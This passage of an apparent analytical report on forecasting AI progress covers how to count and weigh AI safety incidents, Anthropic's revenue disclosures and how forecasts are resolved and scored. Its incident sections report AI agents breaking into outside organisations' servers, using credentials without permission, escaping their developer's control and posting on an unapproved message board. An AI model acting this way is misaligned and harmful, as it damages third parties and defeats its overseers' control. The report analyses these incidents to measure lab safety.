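Whether the break-in meets the EU's definition depends on whether Hugging Face suffered serious harm to its property. It is also unclear how far the Act applies, because the model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never put on the market. The voluntary code fits the case better, since it also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. The break-in clearly meets the AI Incident Database's definition. It also counts as a safety incident for the 2027 predictions, because the agents caused harm and escaped their developer's control.

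The number of incidents depends on what counts as one incident. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack.

| What counts as one incident | Number |
|---|---|
| One underlying failure | 1 |
| Each outside service that the agents entered during the attack | 5 |
| Each third party that OpenAI had notified by late September, including those affected by other tests and training | Dozens |
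| Each agent that took part in the attack | About 700 |

Outsiders can check a count of victims, but counting this way can make one mistake look like a trend. Anthropic's models hacked three organisations during testing, Google's hacked three and Meta's hacked one. There were seven victims and three labs, but one contractor, the security startup Irregular, ran the tests at all three labs. Irregular said that the Meta case involved the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A forecaster who treated the seven break-ins as independent evidence that labs were growing careless would badly overestimate the strength of that evidence.

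### Why a higher count can mean better safety

Outsiders see only the incidents that someone detects and then discloses:

*observed rate = true rate × share detected × share of detected incidents disclosed*

Suppose a lab has 40 incidents in a year, detects a quarter of them and discloses half of those, so the public hears of five. The next year the lab has 24 incidents, but it detects half and discloses three quarters of those, so the public hears of nine. The number of publicly known incidents has risen by 80 per cent, while the number that actually occurred has fallen by 40 per cent.

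Both shares probably rose in 2026. After the break-in, OpenAI put much more computing power into monitoring its agents' reasoning and began a review in which it found dozens of affected third parties. Detection had sometimes depended on luck. According to Booth, Anthropic learned that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access when the model emailed a researcher who was eating lunch in a park.

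Disclosure could fall again because, as Arnold and Llerena warn, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. Alabama's attorney general, for example, subpoenaed OpenAI over the break-in. On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that it was "past time" to define standards for when and how it shares such incidents. Without fixed standards, a lab's reported incident count can change because the lab decides to publish more or fewer incidents.

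Outside researchers can help estimate what share of its own incidents a lab detects. Suppose a lab finds 20 incidents and outsiders, searching independently, find 10, five of which the lab had already found. Since the lab found half of the outsiders' incidents, it seems to detect about half of all incidents, so the total is about 40. Together they have found 25, which leaves about 15 that nobody has found. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If some incidents are easy for everyone to notice, the two lists will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low.

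Outsiders have begun such searches. The research lab Transluce found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website. Nobody has yet published two independent lists that would allow the calculation.

### What a year without incidents shows

Some counts will be zero. California's first report could well show no critical safety incidents, given how few events meet the definition. In the Poisson model used above for releases, the chance of no events in a year is *e^(−λ)*, where λ is the true yearly rate. This chance falls to 5 per cent when

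*λ = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3*

so a year without incidents is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to about three a year. (The interval for Meta's zero releases went up to 3.7 because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5 per cent at each end.)

If officials hear of only a quarter of the events, the limit rises to about 12 a year. Three years without a report would lower the limit to one a year if officials heard of every event, or four if they heard of only a quarter. These limits also depend on the rate staying constant, which is doubtful when the models change every few months.

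### Rates per use, and severity

A lab with more users and agents will have more incidents even if it is just as careful. If incidents double from four to eight while the number of agents triples, the rate per agent falls by a third. This matters for the competition claim because wider use is the main alternative explanation for a rising count. The total still matters because the public suffers eight incidents instead of four.

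The right denominator depends on the kind of incident. It might be the number of conversations for harmful replies to users, and the number of test runs for break-ins during tests. But some test runs are much riskier than others. The test that led to the Hugging Face attack had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their unapproved message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A lab that switched to harder tests could have more incidents even if its model stayed the same.

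Without comparable usage figures from the labs, outsiders usually must use rough substitutes such as revenue or user counts. Neither measures activity inside a lab, where the 2026 break-ins began.

The severity of incidents matters more than their number, because a plain count would give a spam post the same weight as an attack on a company's servers. OpenAI's September disclosures include "agent spam", its term for agents posting unwanted material on other people's sites, and 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to hosting sites. In the Hugging Face attack, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the attack as the most severe activity of its kind that OpenAI has identified.

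Suppose a lab has 99 cases of spam that each cost $1,000 to clean up and one break-in that costs $100 million. Eliminating the spam would cut the number of incidents by 99 per cent but the damage by only about 0.1 per cent. A forecaster should therefore set severity levels in advance and count the incidents at each level separately.

Minor incidents are still worth recording because they can be warnings. The signs OpenAI's staff saw in late May and on 27 June did little damage in themselves. An anonymous employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while". But nobody knows how many minor escapes to expect for each serious one, and the ratio could change as models become more capable.

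Decisions made at the lab are better evidence about the competition claim than the number of incidents that followed. Staff let the test continue after the June alert. According to the same employee, OpenAI did not by default monitor the separate system on which it evaluated models. Both facts fit a lab that puts speed ahead of caution, but they also fit one that misjudged what its models could do. OpenAI responded by introducing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity", which counts somewhat against the claim, though by then the company was under heavy public pressure.

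### Grok and the prediction of no extreme incidents

*AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025, in real use, there would be "no longer any incidents so extreme as in 2023–2024". Its two examples of such incidents were Google's Gemini telling a user to die and Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaving erratically under the name Sydney. A footnote limited the prediction to incidents in which the user had not prompted or otherwise encouraged the behaviour. Its authors later found they could not grade the prediction.

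In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) accepts that this was as extreme as the earlier cases and calls it a potential counterexample. But users had provoked some of the behaviour, and Grok had produced some of it unprompted. The footnote has no rule for a mixture of the two, so the authors left open how much the episode should count.

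The prediction would have been informative if it had been possible to tell whether it came true. If the two examples are a complete list, the rate was one extreme incident a year. At that rate, 2025 would still have had a 37 per cent chance of passing without one. If labs had cut the rate to one every five years, the chance would have been 82 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should have put the probability of the lower rate at 69 per cent after a year without an extreme incident, and at 22 per cent after a year with at least one.

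One repair would be to count an incident only if the chatbot introduces the offensive idea before any user does. Anyone with the transcript could apply this rule, but it would miss cases in which the chatbot answers a user's mild joke with something far more offensive. Another would be to send the same messages to the chatbot's previous version and count the incident if that version rarely gives such replies. This better handles cases in which both the user and the chatbot contribute to the offense, but it requires the lab's help once the old version is no longer available.

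The words "in real use" also matter. If the same prediction had covered 2026, the attack on Hugging Face would not have disproved it, because the agents were taking an internal test.

### A prediction about break-ins in 2027

A prediction for 2027 should cover internal tests, exclude nuisances such as spam, and use a unit that keeps one bad week from inflating the count. One option is to count the months in which a lab's models break into at least one company. A lab then has one break-in month for July whether its models break into one company or fifty. 2026 had about five break-in months: June and July for OpenAI, May for Google, and at least one each for Anthropic and Meta. The total may be higher because OpenAI has not finished its review.

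If the observed rate stays at five a year, the Poisson model gives a 73 per cent chance of at least four break-in months in 2027. If new safeguards lower the rate to two, the chance is 14 per cent. Four is the threshold that best separates the two rates. A forecaster who thinks the rates equally likely should give a 44 per cent chance to the prediction of at least four. Their confidence that the rate has stayed high should rise to 84 per cent if the prediction comes true and fall to 24 per cent if it doesn't. A fault at a shared contractor could produce several break-in months at once, which makes the result somewhat weaker evidence than these calculations imply. Better monitoring would also raise the count, so a low total would be more informative than a high one, as long as the labs kept disclosing what they found.

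The wording allows six months after the end of the year for late disclosures: "During 2027, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta will together have at least four break-in months. A lab has a break-in month for each calendar month in which one of its AI models enters another organisation's computer system by using a software flaw, or a password or other credential that it had no permission to use. The system's owner must not have agreed to the entry, and no person may have told the model to enter that system. Break-ins during training, testing, internal use and customers' use all count, but failed attempts, spam and visits to public pages do not. Several break-ins by one lab's models in the same month count once, and one that continues into another month counts only in the month it began. If a contractor's mistake affects two labs, it counts for each. The lab, the affected organisation or a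 government must have publicly identified the lab's model as responsible by 30 June 2028. If they disagree, or if nobody has published the month of the break-in, three referees chosen before 2027 will decide. The prediction has an estimated 44 per cent probability of being correct."

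## Measuring revenue and where it comes from

Competition puts pressure on a lab only if falling behind hurts it, most obviously through lost sales. To test that part of the competition claim, a forecaster needs to know how much a lab earns and where the money comes from. For years, outsiders relied mostly on figures that labs announced or journalists obtained, until Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026. A company must publish this document before it sells shares to the American public.

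### Ways to measure revenue

A headline about an AI lab's "sales" could refer to recognized revenue, bookings or annualized revenue. Recognized revenue is what a company has earned by delivering its service in a given period, under accounting rules (in the United States, generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP). Bookings are the value of the contracts that customers sign in a period, even if the company delivers the service years later. Suppose a customer signs a three-year contract with a lab on 1 December, worth $36 million, and uses the service evenly. For December, the lab has bookings of $36 million and recognized revenue of $1 million. Its annualized revenue from that customer is $12 million.

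For a growing company, annualized revenue is higher than the revenue of the year just ended. If revenue grows by 10 per cent a month and December's revenue is 1, the whole year's revenue is

*1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + … + 1/1.1¹¹ ≈ 7.5*

Annualized revenue is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so for a growing company the December figure is higher than the year's actual revenue. If revenue grows by 10 per cent a month, it is about 60 per cent higher, and at 20 per cent a month it is more than double. Altman forecast that OpenAI would end 2025 with annualized revenue above $20 billion. If OpenAI was growing by 10 per cent a month, that forecast is compatible with revenue of about $12.5 billion for the year.

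Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 was nearly twice its recognized revenue for the year. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) puts the annualized figure at $9 billion, while *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports recognized revenue of $4.585 billion. Steady growth of about 16 per cent a month would produce a gap of that size. A forecast that Anthropic's 2025 revenue would reach $8 billion would be right for annualized revenue but far too high for recognized revenue, so anyone grading revenue forecasts, such as those in the AI Digest survey, *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, has to check which measure the forecaster meant.

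Companies also annualize in different ways. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the latest 28 days by 13 and adds 12 times one month's subscription fees, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. The result for 31 October 2026 was about $81 billion. Multiplying the third quarter's recognized revenue by four gives $67.8 billion, mainly because the middle of that quarter was two months earlier.

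A small change in usage has a large effect on this measure. Ehsan calculates that the figure rose by about $10 billion in October, which would have required only about $770 million in extra usage fees over four weeks. Anthropic warns that holidays can also move it. Figures in a share filing are also not necessarily audited. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) notes that this calculation rests on internal data that no outsider has verified.

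Sales through cloud companies can also make labs' revenue hard to compare, because they can be reported gross or net. Suppose a customer pays Amazon $100 to use Claude, and Amazon keeps $20. Under gross reporting, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 cost. Under net reporting, it records $80 of revenue. Its profit is the same either way. Which method applies depends largely on whether the lab or the reseller controls the service before the customer receives it. Before Anthropic published its accounts, Futurum Group argued that gross reporting inflated Anthropic's figures relative to those of competitors that report net.

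### Revenue mix and the arithmetic of shares

A lab's revenue mix is the share of its revenue that comes from each source. Analysts usually break revenue down by product (subscriptions, API access, coding tools, advertising), by customer (consumers, businesses, governments) or by channel (direct sales, cloud resellers). If a bank buys a coding tool through Amazon, the same dollar counts as coding revenue, business revenue and reseller revenue, so shares from different breakdowns can't be added together. Categories within one breakdown can also overlap. A programmer might pay for a coding tool through a subscription or per request through the API, and the lab decides which category to record the sale under.

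A line of business can grow quickly while its share falls. Suppose a lab's API revenue rises from $4 billion out of $10 billion to $15 billion out of $50 billion. It has nearly quadrupled, but the total has grown fivefold:

*new share = old share × growth of the line / growth of the total = 40% × 3.75 / 5 = 30%*

A claim that a lab "depends" on a line of business should be based on that line's share of revenue, because the share shows how much of the lab's revenue would disappear with it. This lab has become less dependent on its API, even though it earns far more from it than before. The share may overstate the danger if customers have another way to buy. If Amazon stopped selling Claude, for example, some of its customers would buy from Anthropic directly.

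The dollar amount helps show whether the lab could still pay its bills. EconoTimes reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing, fall due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. That is more than four times its third-quarter revenue. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) found that Anthropic can't cancel about 70 per cent, by value, of its main infrastructure contracts. Because Anthropic can't easily cut these costs, losing even a modest share of revenue could be serious.

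### What Anthropic disclosed

The October filing covered the period up to 30 June 2026, and Anthropic added the third quarter in an amendment on 2 November.

| Period | Revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | |
| 2024 | $386 million | |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | $41.965 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.731 billion | |
| April to June 2026 | $11.555 billion | |
| Six months to 30 June 2026 | $16.286 billion | $80.748 billion |
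| Three months to 30 September 2026 | $16.956 billion | $23.291 billion |

Most of Anthropic's 2026 losses did not involve spending money. Investors held notes and other instruments convertible into Anthropic shares, and when the company's value rose, it had to record the increase in their value as a loss. These changes made up $72.388 billion of the net loss in the first half of 2026. The operating loss for the same six months, which excludes them, was $693 million. Whether a forecast that a lab "loses money" proves correct could depend on which figure is used. The third-quarter accounts are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, so they deserve slightly less trust than audited annual figures.

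Anthropic's revenue comes from metered usage and subscriptions, with none from advertising. Metered usage can include coding tools that charge by use, so it is not quite the same as API revenue. Nearly half of that total revenue passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). All three companies also compete with Anthropic for users.

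Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8.3 billion. Three marketplaces carry nearly half of revenue, so Anthropic can't be counting all of them as customers, or the top five would have a much larger share. The customer figure therefore doesn't show the company's heavier reliance on a few resellers.

Anthropic also counted its large customers by how much revenue each provided over the 12 months to 30 September. More than 11,900 provided at least $100,000, including more than 1,900 that provided at least $1 million and about 250 that provided at least $10 million. It is hard to work out the revenue mix from these counts. If every customer had spent only the minimum for its band, together they would have provided about $5.2 billion, or 15 per cent of the year's revenue. Their true share must be much higher,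 since the top five alone spent more than $5.2 billion. Not all of these customers are businesses. Tully calls the 11,900 "enterprises", but Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, describes them as organisations and "prosumers", meaning individuals who use a product at a professional level.

Nolan reports that Anthropic estimates 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Over nine months, that would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. This matters for safety because a lab that earns this much from customers it ought to refuse has a financial reason to be slow in looking for them, though Anthropic could make the estimate only because it had looked.

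### How far off the earlier estimates were

Two earlier sets of figures can be compared with Anthropic's own. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites Bloomberg's figures for the third quarter, which predate Anthropic's. The data firm PitchBook (2026) made its estimates in early June.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $16.8 billion (Bloomberg) | $16.956 billion |
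| Third-quarter adjusted operating margin | 11% (Bloomberg) | 15% |
| Customers worth over $1 million a year | Over 1,000 in June (PitchBook) | Over 1,900 in September |
| Net revenue retention | 140% to 170% (PitchBook) | About 900% |

Bloomberg's revenue figure was less than 1 per cent too low, but its profit margin figure was four percentage points too low. Adjusted margins leave out costs such as shares given to employees, and people can disagree about which ones to leave out. The customer counts are hard to compare because PitchBook's used the annual value of contracts, while Anthropic's, made nearly four months later, used revenue received.

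PitchBook's estimate of net revenue retention was the furthest off. This measure compares what a group of customers spends now with what they spent a year earlier, so 140 per cent means their spending rose by 40 per cent. PitchBook called its estimate conservative, but Anthropic's figure was more than five times the top of PitchBook's range.

The error changes the explanation for Anthropic's growth. Third-quarter revenue was about 12.3 times its level a year earlier. If retention compares the same two quarters, a rate of 140 per cent would mean that the previous year's customers provided only 11 per cent of the revenue, and new customers the rest. A rate of 900 per cent would mean that the previous year's customers provided about 73 per cent. At that rate, a customer that spent $11,500 in the earlier year would now spend more than $100,000. The number of customers spending that much rose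 from about 950 to 11,900 over the year, and many of the 11,900 may be existing customers that increased their spending.

PitchBook also estimated that enterprises provided 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. The customer counts and the retention rate cannot be used to test this estimate, because some large customers are individuals and some businesses are too small to be counted.

### OpenAI's mix and two company projections

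OpenAI has not yet published accounts of this kind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote in late October that OpenAI's own share offering was expected in 2027. Until then, outsiders know that OpenAI sells subscriptions, API access, and models through Amazon's cloud, among other things, but they have no audited figures for how much of its revenue comes from each.

User numbers are a poor guide to revenue, so ChatGPT's popularity doesn't show that OpenAI depends on consumers, though it may well do so. A million people who each pay $20 a month bring in $240 million a year, as much as 24 business customers that each spend $10 million a year. To compare how much the two labs depend on consumers, a forecaster would need both labs to draw the line between consumers and businesses in the same place.

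Company projections of total revenue are easier to find than projections of where it will come from, and one of Anthropic's projections of total revenue has already been partly tested. Fortune (2026) later reported that in December 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told one of its journalists it was "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year. By June 2026 Anthropic had moved ahead in reported revenue, according to AJC (2026).

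Amodei's forecast cannot yet be judged properly, although it appears to have come true six months early. He did not name a measure, and the June comparison used annualized figures that the companies had announced themselves. If one company reports cloud sales gross and the other reports them net, the one with lower sales could appear to be ahead. Recognized revenue would be a fairer basis for comparison, but OpenAI has not yet published its accounts.

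Futurum Group also reported that Anthropic expected positive cash flow by 2027 or 2028, but Anthropic's operations had already generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. The projection was too pessimistic, at least for those six months, although computing bills due over the following year could still make cash flow negative.

A company would have more influence over whether a projection of its revenue mix comes true. For example, it could meet a target for business revenue by moving its heaviest individual users to a business plan.

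### Whether competition ties revenue to the newest models

If customers leave whenever a rival offers a better model, a lab has to keep launching new models to keep its revenue, and most of that revenue should come from recent ones. This seems true of Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of its current revenue comes from models no more than six months old, and concludes that new models seem to be key to its growth.

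The rival explanation is that businesses already using Claude may switch to each new version without considering OpenAI. They may have good reason to upgrade, since customers' cost per task was 40 per cent lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, according to Anthropic's filing, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

Growth alone could account for most of the 80 per cent. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.731 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $16.956 billion in the third. If existing spending had stayed on old models and all the additional spending had gone to models launched in between, those new models would have provided 72 per cent of third-quarter revenue.

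Routine upgrading could produce the same result without any growth. Suppose a lab launches a model every two months, and each customer switches to the newest one at irregular intervals averaging three months. About 81 per cent of revenue would then come from models less than six months old, even if the lab had no rivals. The high share is therefore weak evidence about competition. If a share this high were 90 per cent likely when the competition claim is true and 80 per cent likely when it is false, observing it would raise the probability of the claim from 50 to only 53 per cent.

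A better test is what happens to a lab's revenue when its models fall behind. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz connects the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals'. He writes that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If customers simply upgraded, a rival's success should have made little difference to Anthropic's growth.

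Astra is unlikely to have caused most of the slowdown, because Amazon put it on general sale only three weeks before the quarter ended. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that usage is seasonally weak in the third quarter. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew by about 11 per cent a month between late May and the end of September, then by 14 per cent in October. That recovery is consistent with the seasonal explanation, but also with the competitive one, since customers were using Opus 5.5 by the time of the filing.

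Anthropic's costs give some reason to doubt that customers were leaving in large numbers. It spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing power under short-term commitments, which cost far more than its long-term contracts. A company with falling demand would be unlikely to pay extra for capacity at short notice, unless it needed the computers for research.

A lab can have retention of 900 per cent and still have lost many customers to its rivals, because rapid growth in spending by the remaining customers hides the losses. If three of ten equally large customers leave and the other seven each spend 13 times as much as before, retention is still about 900 per cent.

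Prices are stronger evidence of competition. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that contractual discounts and price cuts on new model versions lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about 5 per cent of second-quarter revenue. Nolan suggests that rivals' price cuts may have been the cause. A lab whose customers would never leave has less reason to offer discounts, though it might still lower prices to increase use as its costs fall.

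According to Mowshowitz, the filing also contains a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI systems take over the work of improving AI. This claim is more informative than a general warning about competitors because it connects competition to a specific, risky line of research. It supports the view that rivalry affects what Anthropic builds, but not necessarily that customers leave after each rival's launch.

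### A prediction about cloud sales

Sales through cloud marketplaces can help show whether customers compare labs or simply upgrade from one Claude model to the next. A business that buys Claude through Amazon can try another lab's model without finding a new supplier, and since September 2026 the choices have included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If customers compare labs, Anthropic should face more competition in these marketplaces than in its direct sales, and the marketplaces' share of its revenue should fall. There is less reason to expect that share to change if customers simply upgrade.

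The marketplace share is also more practical than the quarterly API share used in the earlier revenue prediction, because labs may never publish the API figure. Anthropic has already disclosed its marketplace share as a business risk, so it will probably keep reporting it. *Anthropic* (Singh, 2026) reports that the company has since priced its stock at $83 a share, and public companies must file annual reports.

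"Nearly half" is imprecise, so the threshold should be well below it. A forecaster might give a share under 45 per cent a 60 per cent chance if customers compare labs and a 30 per cent chance if they simply upgrade. The second figure is as high as 30 per cent because Anthropic could also lower the share by persuading large customers to buy directly and save the reseller's fee. Someone who thinks the two explanations are equally likely should give the prediction a 45 per cent chance. Their belief that customers compare labs should rise to 67 per cent if the prediction comes true and fall to 36 per cent if it doesn't.

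An accounting change could also decide the result. Suppose a lab earns half its revenue through resellers that keep a fifth of each sale. If it switched from gross to net reporting, the reseller share would fall from 50 to 44 per cent without any change in what customers buy. The prediction therefore has to fix the accounting method:

"Anthropic's annual report will show that less than 45 per cent of the revenue it recognized in calendar year 2027 came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If the report gives a dollar amount for these sales, the share is that amount divided by total revenue. If it gives only a phrase, the prediction is wrong at 'nearly half' or more and right at 'about 40 per cent' or less. Three referees chosen before 2027 will interpret any other wording. If Anthropic has switched between gross and net reporting of these sales since its October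 2026 filing, the referees will recalculate the share by the old method. The prediction is void if they lack the figures to do so, or if Anthropic has not published the share by 31 March 2028. If it is not void, the estimated probability that it is correct is 45 per cent."

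## Resolving and scoring a set of forecasts

Resolving a forecast means deciding, after its deadline, whether it came true. The prediction about Anthropic's cloud sales names a document, a deadline and three referees for this purpose. But even careful wording can fail if a company changes its terms or a source disappears. Once enough forecasts have resolved, a scoring rule can measure how good the forecaster was.

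### Who decides, and on what source

The strictest resolution rules leave almost nothing to the judge's discretion. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index score for OpenAI’s highest scoring*, forecasters predicted what OpenAI's best score on that index would be at the end of 2025. Only the final value published on 31 December counts, and scores marked as estimates are excluded. Such a rule works only if the index stays the same.

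Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* has rules for changes in METR's data. METR estimates the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI model can complete about half the time. Forecasters predict how quickly this "time horizon" doubles. If METR replaces its tasks with a clear successor of similar difficulty, the question is resolved using the new tasks. If a model has seen the tasks in training, the judge can adjust or reject its score. The judge may also include a 2026 model that METR tests after the year ends. Eli Lifland, an *AI 2027* author, makes the final decision.

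Discretion like this is risky if the judge has a stake in the answer. Lifland also judged the AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025 and chose its scoring method, so he stayed anonymous on its leaderboard, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Anonymity removes the temptation to improve his public ranking. His well-known views on AI progress could still influence a close decision, which is a reason to appoint several referees whose views differ.

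### When to annul a question

Annulling a question means cancelling it so that it doesn't affect anyone's score. This is right when a condition is never met (for example, when too few labs lose first place to test the release prediction), when a source closes without a successor, or when a term no longer refers to anything. A surprising outcome does not justify annulment, nor does an outcome nobody had thought of if the wording covers it.

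Annulment can be a large risk. A user on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* informally polled METR's staff about time horizons at the end of 2026. Respondents gave, on average, about a 40 per cent chance that the question would resolve as ambiguous.

Annulling questions can also bias the set that survives. Suppose a lab has a 40 per cent chance of reaching a dangerous capability level this year. The chance that it abolishes the category first, which annuls the question, is 50 per cent if it is going to reach the level and 10 per cent if it is not. The question then survives 74 per cent of the time, and the answer is yes in only 27 per cent of those cases. A forecaster who wants a good score should therefore say 27 per cent, even though the chance of reaching the level is 40 per cent. When a lab controls the definition of a term, it is better to have referees apply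 the old definition than to annul the question.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest's survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents. The organisers promoted it on Twitter, through a mailing list and among people they knew (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Some well-known AI researchers shared their answers, which may have brought in their followers.

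The respondents were not a representative sample of experts. Epoch AI reports that 73 per cent said they had some experience in AI, but four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that this would end extremely badly.

The group forecast scores on some tests of AI ability well. Its median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the best model scored 40.7 per cent. It did worse on the public's reaction, expecting 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6 per cent did. Its largest miss was on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, for which the median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

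Part of this error came from the survey itself. It gave respondents a starting total of about $4.7 billion, which used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. If respondents simply multiplied the figure they saw, the median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times:

| | Starting revenue | Growth | Revenue at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
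| Median forecast | $4.7 billion | 3.4 times | $16.0 billion |
| Same growth, corrected start | $6.4 billion | 3.4 times | $21.8 billion |
| Outcome | $6.4 billion | 4.75 times | $30.4 billion |

By this calculation, the outdated figure explains $5.8 billion of the $14.4 billion shortfall, and unexpectedly fast growth explains the other $8.6 billion. But the split depends on which error we correct first. Correcting growth first would attribute $8.1 billion to the outdated figure. Ratios avoid this problem. The outcome was 1.9 times the forecast, which is 1.36 (the error in the starting figure) multiplied by 1.40 (the error in growth), so the two errors mattered about equally.

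Epoch AI attributes more of the error to underestimated growth. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from $6.4 billion would give only $19.2 billion. The survey also mentioned OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion for 2025, and anyone who started from that figure would have been less affected by the outdated total. Confusion between annualized and full-year revenue probably mattered less, since only two of the 33 written explanations were clearly about the full year.

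Binksmith and colleagues also had to change the question's resolution rule after people had answered, because xAI bought the social network X during 2025, and X's revenue had nothing to do with xAI's models. They decided to estimate xAI's AI revenue separately, which was still the quantity people had been trying to predict.

The date of a forecast matters too. In February 2025 the median on Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) was $15.7 billion, close to the survey's. It had risen to $20.6 billion by November, according to Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, and Metaculus later showed $29.8 billion. The last figure is almost exactly right, but by then most of the year's growth had already happened. AI Digest's leaderboard partly corrects for differences in timing with a second ranking limited to people who answered before OpenAI announced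 its o3 model in December 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st overall but eighth among the 138 early respondents.

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran another survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. Its questions cover the whole year, so there will be no final results until 2027.

### Four questions about OpenAI's risk levels

The 2025 survey also included a question on whether OpenAI would report higher risk levels for its models. Under its original Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated four kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical.

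| Level OpenAI would report by the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least medium on cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| At least high on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| At least medium on model autonomy | 65% | Yes | 0.1225 |
| At least high on persuasion | 40% | Annulled | |

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying it would handle the risk through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The organisers annulled the question because no later report could settle it.

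The question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats was harder to decide. The new framework tracked only biological and chemical capabilities, and in May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues wrote that this question would also resolve as ambiguous. They later resolved it as yes. Epoch AI's judgement that GPT-5.2 met the old condition of giving meaningful help to someone with basic training supports that decision. But the question was about a rating that OpenAI no longer issued, and the organisers changed their minds after seeing what its models could do. In July 2026 the same question on Metaculus, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, was still unresolved, with an estimate of 10 per cent.

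The effect of this decision shows up in the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

*Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²*

Here *N* is the number of questions, *pᵢ* is the probability given to question *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. For the three resolved questions the score is

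*(0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) / 3 = 0.2575*

The median forecasts scored slightly worse than 0.25, the score someone with no information would get by answering 50 per cent every time. If the organisers had annulled the disputed question, their score would have been 0.141, which is much better.

Neither result shows whether the forecasters had any skill. If the true chances were 60, 30 and 65 per cent, a forecaster who stated exactly those chances would still have about a 40 per cent chance of scoring worse than someone who said 50 per cent every time. With forecasts this close to 50 per cent, the better forecaster would need about 100 independent questions to have a 95 per cent chance of coming out ahead. The survey's questions weren't independent, because a general jump in AI ability would raise several risk levels at once.

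Some respondents expected OpenAI to avoid reporting high risk levels because they invite scrutiny. A lab racing its rivals would have that incentive, so the increases OpenAI did report count slightly against the competition claim. The removal of the persuasion category would count slightly in the claim's favour if OpenAI did it to avoid an awkward rating, but its stated plans to handle persuasion elsewhere are also a plausible explanation.

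### Calibration, the logarithmic score and baselines

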